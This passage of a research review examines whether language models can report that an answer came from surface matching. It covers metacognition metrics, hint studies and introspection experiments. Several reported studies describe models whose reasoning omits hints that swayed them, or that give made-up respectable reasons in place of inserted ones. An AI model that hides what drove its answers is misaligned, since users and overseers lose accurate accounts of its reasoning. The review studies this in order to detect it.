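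Calibration error is less useful for this purpose. It measures the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, usually after grouping answers by confidence. In Cacioli's example, a model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time gets a near-perfect score, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *AwarenessBench* uses calibration error for its confidence task, so a high score on that task doesn't show that a model can pick out its errors.

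### How the test goes wrong

Asking a model to judge its answer can reveal that the original question contained a trick. If researchers ask "Did you notice that the lion has gone hungry for only three days?", they tell the model what it should have noticed. Asking only about suspicious answers has a similar effect when a model sees several questions in a row. The safest procedure is to ask about every answer in the same words, refer only to the original question, and test the variants in separate conversations.

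Showing the model the variant has a different drawback, because the model can solve the variant before giving its judgment. If it then reports that its answer would have changed, that is true of the answer it worked out after being warned of a difference, but may not be true of the answer it would give without the warning. Researchers can check for this by asking for the new answer along with the judgment, and by testing the model on the variant alone. If the model solves the variant during the comparison but fails it alone, the comparison has changed the behavior that the judgment was supposed to describe.

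With too few matched answers, the AUROC estimate is too imprecise to be useful. Even in the 100-answer example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .50 to .67, so the model might be guessing. If only 10 answers were matched and the rates were the same, the interval would run from about .44 to .73. To narrow it to .05 on either side, researchers would need about 280 correct answers if 40% were matched, or about 860 if 10% were. Benchmarks of correctness already have this problem with strong models, which make few errors. In the atlas, half of the model-subject combinations had 20 or fewer errors.

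The model may also be judging a different answer from the one that was labeled. In the Delegate Game, when models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their original ones. Labels based on ten tries, as in the previous section, reduce this problem, but researchers should still ask about an answer the model has just given and check that it is the usual one.

Finally, ordinary data errors can reverse a finding. The first version of the atlas reported an AUROC of .530 for GPT-oss-120B. In 980 of the model's 1,500 replies, the software had failed to find a confidence rating and had filled in 50. Without those replies, the AUROC was .800. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, an automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers because they were inside longer sentences. The study had reported that, across all four models, the less accurate a model was, the more informative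 its confidence. After the correction, this pattern was weaker on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have asked a model which of its correct answers came from surface matching and then scored each reply against altered versions of the questions. A few studies have done part of this.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) is the closest study to this question. The researchers asked 18 models several kinds of question about their own behavior, including "Will this perturbation change your answer?" To check the responses to that question, they sampled several answers to the original prompt and several to the edited one, and compared the most common answer to each. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school math problem whose answer was 623. After the researchers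 inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 tries and Gemini in all 10. Both models had said that the statement would not change their answer.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and fail to see that a harmless-looking instruction matters. When Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a function that finds the largest item in a list, three of its five attempts used no explicit loop. When they also told it to introduce variables with names such as "for_" and "while_", all five attempts used a loop. Asked whether the instruction would have this effect, the model said no, reasoning that it would probably still use a built-in function.

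Zeng and colleagues avoid the accuracy problem by measuring skill, which is a model's accuracy minus that of a dummy predictor that always gives the most common reply. If a model's answers change only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is 95% accurate but has a skill of 0. In the 100-answer example, skill would be .64 − .60 = .04. The models they tested had some skill but were far from perfect, and several of the strongest were worse than smaller ones at predicting whether their answer would change.

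Zeng and colleagues' experiment is nearly the right one, but it doesn't separate matched answers from understood ones. It measures whether an answer changes when someone inserts a misleading statement, not whether it stays the same when the facts change. It also isn't limited to right answers. A test of matching would need edits that change the correct answer, and a check that the model is familiar with the original.

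In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were confident they could do. Kale and Nadadur then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions into another language and changed the numbers by about 15%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 labeled 79% of the altered tasks infeasible, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the original confidence came from memorized material.

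The result shows that the models' claims about what they can do are unstable, but the reason is uncertain. Nobody checked whether the models had memorized the original tasks. Changing every number in a medical or engineering problem can also make the problem inconsistent, so some of the refusals may have been correct. The researchers inspected only 10% of the altered tasks by hand. The study compares one claim with another, so it can't show which answers came from surface matching.

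The riddles that Fascendini and colleagues collected could provide the right kind of labels if someone also asked the model how it reached each answer. But 30 riddles are too few to judge any single model. Even if a model solved all the originals and failed exactly half of the variants, its AUROC would have a margin of error of about ±.14.

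## What models say about how they reached an answer

Researchers can check a model's account of how it reached an answer if they have other evidence of what produced it. To get that evidence, they have planted hints, edited reasoning traces and followed calculations through the hidden states. Psychologists had already run similar tests on people, who often gave convincing reasons for choices that had other causes.

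### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

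People can overlook a cause of their answer even when they remember it. In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions that asked them, for example, to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the hinted answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

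Even those admissions are hard to check. Since 10% of students would have given the target answer anyway, the pairs account for only about half of the target answers, and nobody can tell which ones. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare totals. For each of the eight target words, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced, and got ratios from 0 to 244%. Even a ratio of 100% would not have shown that the students who reported an influence were the ones who had been influenced. Tests of models can avoid this problem because researchers can ask a model the same question many times and label each answer.

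People also credit things that made no difference. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. Everyone in this group said that the useless hint had helped and that the moving cord had not.

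Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, using general beliefs about why people do things, rather than consulting a memory of what happened in their minds. The best evidence for this comes from outsiders who only read a description of an experiment. Their predictions about what would matter closely resembled the participants' reports of what had mattered. For the word pairs, both the predictions and the reports were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects.

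On this account, people are often right about their reasons. A driver who says "I stopped because the light changed" is right because the cause is obvious and plausible, and a passenger could have given the same explanation. A true report therefore doesn't prove that someone introspected.

The experiments don't show how often people are wrong about what influences them in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They admit they were no better at predicting what would influence participants than the participants were at reporting it. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also didn't try coaching people in introspection or interrupting them mid-decision.

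### How a model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a similar test on models, because the problems are short enough for researchers to trace much of the calculation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, but replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the right answer became much less likely, the component mattered. The components they identified this way in Llama 3 8B accounted for 96% of its performance on basic arithmetic.

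They then looked at individual neurons, the small units that make up these components. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers, and most of them followed simple rules. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to different patterns, such as one of the two numbers falling within a certain range. Each rule makes the right answer, 158, only slightly more likely, but together they make it the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table of answers.

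The answers of a model that calculates this way can still change with the numbers in the question, so the model is not necessarily surface matching. Monitoring depends on whether the model can describe the method.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model could not tell how it had reached its answer. Researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two paths at once. One path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimates the sum at about 92. (The exact sum of 36 and 60 is 96, but this path is only approximate.) The other path uses the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and the closest such number to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

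When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described using the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is partly true, since the 6 and the 9 did determine the last digit. But the traced paths combine that digit with an estimate, without carrying.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote. No text described how to add in its hidden states, so it developed its own method during training. If this is right, the model can explain addition very well and still be wrong about how it reached its answer.

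This is only one sum in one model, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The same research also found that the model's written steps matched its calculation when it worked out the square root of 0.64. The researchers found the step of taking the square root of 64 in its hidden states. But when the model had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

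### Three sources of a true report

A model could give the same true account of how it reached an answer in different ways. It could read its own transcript, which includes any working it wrote down. It could use general knowledge of how such problems are usually solved, as Nisbett and Wilson believe people do. Or it could have access to the computation, meaning that its report depends on something in its hidden states that reflects how the answer arose.

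Suppose a model correctly reports that it recited the solution to the riddle about the cowboy and his horse.

| Source of the report | Why the model might say it recited the riddle | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Its working mentions a well-known riddle | Remove the working and ask again |
| General knowledge | Models often recite famous riddles | See whether it says the same about equally famous riddles that it worked out |
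| Access to the computation | Its hidden states are different when it recalls an answer | Change those states and see whether the report changes |

Someone who only wants to find answers produced by surface matching can use a model's reports whatever they are based on, as long as they are accurate. Reports based on general knowledge are the least promising, because they will be the same for every question that looks equally familiar. Reports based on a transcript can differ between such questions, but only if the working includes what influenced the answer.

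### Whether models mention a hint

Researchers test whether models report what influenced their answers by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a user's opinion about the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues.

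Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

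The rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone, two of the methods gave the same classification barely more often than expected by chance.

In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation may be that a final answer is usually a short justification of the chosen option and leaves out most of the earlier reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgments.

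Young also cites a result that is more worrying for tests of surface matching. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. When a model gets a question right by matching it to familiar text, the resemblance has acted as a helpful hint. It is also harder to identify than a real hint, because it appears nowhere in the prompt.

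*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a reasoning trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one example, a model was asked whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model reasoned that mercury's high viscosity would slow the coin down, and answered no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it reasoned that mercury's low viscosity would offer little resistance, and answered yes. The trace never mentioned the professor. The hint may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. If so, the trace correctly describes the last part of the process but omits what started it.

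Even a flawless derivation can leave out that the model recalled the answer first, which is the detail that matters for judging whether it relied on surface matching.

### Whether models admit what their own reasoning did

A model might still report an influence when asked about it directly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a sentence with an instruction to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, and either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name).

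Without an inserted reason, three models included the obvious choice more than 99% of the time. With an extreme reason inserted, DeepSeek-R1 included it 26% of the time and the two Qwen models about 8%. The researchers then asked the models why the obvious choice was missing. They counted a reply as an admission only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| | Admitted an extreme reason | Admitted a mild reason |
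|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Most of the other replies gave respectable reasons unrelated to the insertion, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Some of the rates may be too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question after every run, including runs in which the model had listed the item anyway. DeepSeek-R1 listed the item in 44% of the runs with a mild reason. Leaving those runs out could raise its admission rate to as high as 63%. The same correction would raise the other rates by about five points at most.

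It is hard to tell whether the models couldn't identify the reason or withheld it. At least one reply described the inserted text in detail, so that model apparently still had access to its earlier reasoning. All three models also acknowledged a mild reason much more often than an extreme one, although the inserted text was equally plain in both cases. This suggests that they withheld the reason. Hao and colleagues also found that hidden-state patterns associated with deception and flattery were strongly active while models made up their explanations.

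Asking about surface matching could meet the same reluctance, although reciting an answer is less embarrassing than hating humans.

### Whether models notice changes to their reasoning

A model with a reliable record of its own reasoning should notice when someone changes the written version. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They altered half of a set of finished reasoning traces, then inserted each trace as though the model had just written it. The model had to say whether its trace had been changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

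The models did only slightly better than guessing, and only when the researchers warned them that changes were possible. Even when the whole second half of a trace was missing, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than chance. Models often had just as much trouble noticing that their entire trace came from another model.

Napa and colleagues then repeated the test with traces that other models had written. If the models were comparing the text with some knowledge of how they reason, they should have been better at spotting changes to their own traces. None of the four showed a significant difference, and two scored slightly higher on other models' traces. With about 200 questions in each condition, though, the margin of error for the difference is around 10 points, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

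The changes that models did notice suggest that they were only proofreading, since an irrelevant step stands out to any careful reader, even one who didn't write the rest. When the researchers told the models that one step was new and asked which, the models found an irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They almost never found a step that the researchers had paraphrased, or the place where one was missing. In a related test, models also failed to notice an inserted step that was on topic but didn't follow from the reasoning.

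The researchers couldn't test the leading commercial models because outside users can't insert reasoning into them. When the tested models report accurately from the transcript, they seem to be reading it as anyone else would. That wouldn't help with an answer that a model gave without writing out any reasoning.

### Planting a concept in the hidden states

To test for access to the computation, researchers have to change the computation while leaving the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does this through concept injection. To find a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded a Claude model's hidden state as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the hidden states while the model was responding to a different prompt:

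$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original state, $\mathbf{v}$ is the pattern for bread and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Lindsey requires four things before he counts a report as introspective awareness:

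- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- **Internality:** the model didn't work out its state by reading its own output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state, instead of just blurting out the word.

The grounding criterion rules out reports that rest only on general knowledge, and the internality criterion rules out those that rest on the transcript. A model injected with the concept "bread" might easily start talking about bread, notice this and conclude that someone had injected the concept. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept. He acknowledges that his evidence for the last criterion is indirect.

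Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports that the standard Claude models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections also didn't make the models more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But the results depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 injections produced a reply that suggested awareness.

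Another of his experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can tell where its answer came from. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind and forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into the hidden states from before the reply, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it. Injecting the same pattern after the reply had no similar effect.

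The text was the same either way, so the model's account of its answer must have depended partly on its earlier hidden states. This is the best evidence here that a model's account of how it reached an answer can draw on the computation that produced it. The model also made up reasons why "bread" had come to mind, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students did when explaining why they had named Tide. It can apparently check whether a word fits what it was about to say without having information about why the word came up.

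Lindsey stresses that models fail most of the time, that the mechanism may be shallow and specialized, and that injection creates a situation that never arises in ordinary use. Nobody has shown that recalling an answer leaves a state that a model can detect in the same way.

Fine-tuning is a less artificial way to create a cause that researchers know about. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, mention several studies in which researchers trained models to report their internal states. In one of these, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) studied models that describe how much each consideration counts in their own choices. In related work by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked.

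Such reports can be true without a transcript to read, and a model couldn't use general knowledge to identify a preference that researchers had just trained into it. But they describe lasting habits rather than how the model reached a particular answer. A model might correctly report that it tends to recite riddles, yet be unable to identify which answers it recited. A later section covers a separate method, training models to admit individual shortcuts.

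### Whether noticing something odd is introspection

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on two large models with public files, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of trials in which it gave a usable reply, but it named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. When it named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it.

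Some of the detections may also come from a tendency to say yes. Under one of the stronger injection settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it could feel it had hands and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate in the same layer, so the tendency doesn't seem to explain all the detections. These answers do show that a few unrelated yes-or-no questions are not a strong enough control.

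Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether even the real detections are introspection. In the original experiment, a trial is either normal or has an injection, so a model can succeed by noticing that something is odd. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported an injected thought in these trials too.

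The models made that mistake partly because they could only answer "injection" or "nothing". Singh and colleagues therefore gave them a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Gemma mostly chose "nothing". Neither could reliably distinguish a strange prompt from a change to its hidden states.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because processing an instruction to be obsessed with bread also changes the model's hidden states. A model that could inspect its states might find something unusual in both cases and be unable to tell where it came from. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. But their experiment shows that detecting an injection isn't enough to establish that a model is monitoring its own computation.

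They also argue that no behavioral test could establish introspection in the strong sense. Everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, including tasks that nobody considers introspection, such as labeling a film review as positive. Strong introspection would need a second process that takes the process doing the task as its subject, and finding it would require evidence from inside the model.

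A test for surface matching only needs reports that track how each answer arose, so it doesn't require introspection in this strong sense. But a general sense that something is odd would probably track something else. A recited answer closely follows text the model has seen many times, so it may be among the least unusual things the model produces. An altered riddle might seem odd because it conflicts with the familiar version, but nothing in the original would seem odd, even though the model answers it correctly by reciting.

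## Testing whether the judgment is about the model itself

A model can often use general knowledge alone, such as which riddles are famous, to identify answers that came from surface matching. Any other model with the same knowledge could do this just as well. Researchers use the term "privileged access" for information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. They test for it by giving an outside observer the same task and checking whether the model does better.

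### Comparing the model with a second model

In the 100-answer example, the model flagged 12 of its 40 matched answers and 8 of its 60 understood ones, for an AUROC of .58. Suppose researchers show the same questions and answers to a second model and ask which answers the first model reached by surface matching. The second model flags 14 of the 40 matched answers and 8 of the 60 others. With yes-or-no replies, AUROC depends only on the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$, so the second model scores

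$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + H - F}{2} = \frac{1 + .35 - .133}{2} \approx .61.$$

The second model did slightly better, even though it can't see the first model's hidden states. The result is therefore no evidence that the first model has self-knowledge. Its score of .58 could come entirely from recognizing questions that are difficult for models in general. The test could still have missed some self-knowledge, because with only 100 answers the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of up to about .12.

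Similar scores also don't mean that the two models flagged the same answers. The second model left 26 matched and 52 understood answers unflagged. If the first model flagged only one answer in each of these groups, it added almost nothing. But if it flagged 10 of the 26 and 2 of the 52, it picked up something that the second model missed. (A third model might have picked it up too, so this wouldn't prove privileged access.)

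Another difficulty is that one model may simply be a better judge than the other. Researchers can correct for this by having each model judge both. If $S_{A \to B}$ is the score of model $A$ when it judges model $B$, the average advantage of judging oneself is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{A \to A} - S_{B \to A}) + (S_{B \to B} - S_{A \to B})\big].$$

If $B$ is better at judging everyone, this lowers the first difference and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels out.

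Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) show why the correction matters in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each model's answers to exam questions were right. When the judges could see the answers, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did, because it knew more of the material and could more often tell whether an answer was right. When the judges saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. A test of surface matching avoids part of this problem because it includes only right answers, so knowing the right answer doesn't help the judge.

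### Asking about AI models in general

A simpler control uses the same model but changes the question. Researchers ask whether a capable AI model would still have given this answer, instead of asking "Would you still have given this answer?" If the replies to both questions are equally accurate, asking the model about itself did not improve its accuracy.

*Strangers to Themselves* applies this control to 12 model setups from six companies, using nine sets of behavioral tests. One set measures, for each exam subject, how often a model abandons a right answer when the user pushes back. Each model predicted its own rates, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the actual rates.

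| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | .19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | .28 |
| The model, given the exact questions | .24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | .35 |
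| Other models' actual behavior, averaged | .53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but the difference between asking about "you" and asking the generic question was within the margin of error. The last two rows have an unfair advantage, because an average of several models is less noisy than one model's predictions. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions correlated at .27 with its own behavior and .25 with the behavior of the others.

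Some tests left very little about themselves for the models to know. Exam subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in that test was specific to one model. On some tests of how models act as agents, the share was about 97%, but self-prediction still did poorly. Some of these agent tests showed the models only the start of a long interaction, though, which would make any prediction difficult.

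The word "you" did affect how much bad behavior models predicted. For behaviors where a high rate would be harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates for themselves that were .15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact questions, the gap was .09. A model might likewise underestimate its own surface matching, so the generic question could give a better estimate of how common matching is.

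A third control leaves out the language model and gives a simple classifier only the words of the question. Singh and colleagues used it to recheck a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of conflicts between a model's memory and the text of a prompt. A prompt might claim, for example, that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the model's hidden states to measure how strongly it held the remembered answer, and sorted the results into three levels. Gemma 3 27B could predict the right level 48% of the time, which they took as a sign of introspection. But a classifier given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. Some facts are better known than others, and the names alone are enough to predict which.

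### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models to predict features of responses the models had not given, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your output?" or whether they would have picked the option that makes more money. The models had to reply without any written reasoning. The researchers then ran the original prompt separately to check the predictions.

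Without training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common response. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on equal numbers of examples of Llama's behavior. They also fine-tuned both models on examples of GPT-4o's behavior.

| | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

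These scores are for kinds of task that were not in the training examples. By the formula above, models' average advantage in predicting themselves is about 15 percentage points. More training examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. Similarly, *Introspective Coupling* reports that models trained to explain themselves described their current behavior better than the older behavior their training examples came from. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have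 kept describing the old behavior.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its response may work out the response in its hidden states and then read off the character, much as a person thinks of a word to name its first letter. This fits their findings that the models struggled with anything that depended on a longer response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and that the training did not consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge.

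Self-simulation would help a model detect surface matching, because a model that could silently answer an altered version of a question would know whether its answer would change. Two later studies trained models on questions of this kind, and neither found a consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve self-prediction in three families of models, but when they tested the trained models on one another, the gains did not consistently depend on a model predicting itself.

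Karvonen and colleagues used much smaller models than Llama 70B and GPT-4o, which may be part of the reason. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find that models learned to describe their own internal workings better than other models trained to describe those same workings, even when the other models were more capable. It also found that one model explained another better when the two were more alike, which raises a problem for all of these experiments.

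### Whether resemblance explains the advantage

A model might predict itself best simply by giving the reply that comes naturally to it, without any access to its own states, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test to separate this explanation from introspection. They used 21 publicly downloadable models, including some that differed only in the random seed used for training.

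The task was to compare two sentences, one of which is ungrammatical. Researchers can measure a model's preference directly, from the probability it gives to each sentence, and can also ask it which sentence is better English. Song and colleagues correlated what each model $A$ said with the direct preferences of each model $B$, including $A$ itself. In simplified form, they then fitted

$$r(\text{said}_A, \text{direct}_B) = a + b \cdot \text{similarity}(A, B) + c \cdot [A = B],$$

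where the last bracket is 1 when a model is paired with itself and 0 otherwise. If models have privileged access, $c$ should be positive, because a model's replies should fit its own preferences better than resemblance alone predicts.

They found no sign of this. A model's replies fitted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but they didn't fit the model itself any better than this similarity would predict. The results were the same when models chose between two possible next words, even when the text was a string of random words, where no right answer would steer all the models toward the same choice.

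Of these studies, this one controls most carefully for resemblance, but it covers only language judgments by models that were not trained to predict themselves. Even a model's own replies correlated with its direct preferences at .25 at most, so a small amount of privileged access would be hard to detect.

Two studies that found an advantage in models without special training did not control for resemblance in this way. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. Models predicted a particular word in their next response, predicted how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, and identified which of five wordings of a question had led to a given response. They also wrote clues from which a fresh copy of the same model had to guess a secret word. On average, models scored higher on tests of their own behavior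 than other models did on the same tests, a statistically significant difference (p = .021).

In the clue game, two copies of a model that associate the same words will do well even if neither has access to its own states. The dilemmas are better evidence of self-knowledge. When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would decide after reasoning, its prediction was closer to its eventual decision than its immediate answer was. It could not have done this just by giving its first reaction, but the prompt to predict may simply have made it consider the dilemma more broadly.

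In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations instead of predictions. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models then predicted its verdict on a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had reached the same verdict, even when those models were stronger.

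This comes close to testing for surface matching, because it checks whether an explanation shows how the answer would change with the facts. But resemblance could account for the advantage here too. Another model may reach the same verdict for different reasons, and its explanation would then give the wrong ones. If the original model explains its verdict by thinking about the patient again, it will tend to weigh the facts the same way, without consulting any record of its first decision.

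### When most models fail on the same questions

If all models failed on the same questions, an outside observer could predict a model's failures perfectly, and self-knowledge could not improve the prediction. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that overlap in models' failures hid privileged access in earlier studies. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question.

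On the full sets of questions, the model's own states gave no reliable advantage. But on factual questions, the two models were either both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that detected only whether the second model would succeed would have been right about the first model about as often.

Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, probes of the model's own states predicted its success better than outside probes did in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. They found no advantage on mathematics questions selected the same way.

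The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage comes from retrieving facts, since models differ in what they remember. The difficulty of a math problem depends more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

This method of selecting questions may exaggerate the advantage. Any sign in the second model's states that it will succeed is misleading about the first model on every selected question, because the first model fails whenever the second succeeds. This makes the lack of an advantage in mathematics more striking. The result on factual questions is encouraging for detecting surface matching, since reciting an answer also involves retrieval. However, the probes predicted whether retrieval would succeed, not whether the model had retrieved an answer instead of working it out.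 They also read the hidden states directly, so the result doesn't show that a model can report the same information.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to answer yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the questions where one said yes and the other said no, and checked whether the model that said yes did better. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is a rank correlation related to gamma that runs from −1 to +1. It averaged only .037 on factual questions and .025 on olympiad mathematics.

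Even these small values probably don't reflect self-knowledge. On any question, a strong model that usually outputs "yes" will tend to beat a weak model that usually outputs "no". When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except a set of competition mathematics problems, where tau averaged .072.

The exception came from pairs in which only one model had been trained for extended reasoning. It arose because the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it and then reported how it had gone. Between two reasoning models, which could both do this, the relationship was not statistically significant. Letting a model reason before it judges whether it used surface matching carries the same risk.

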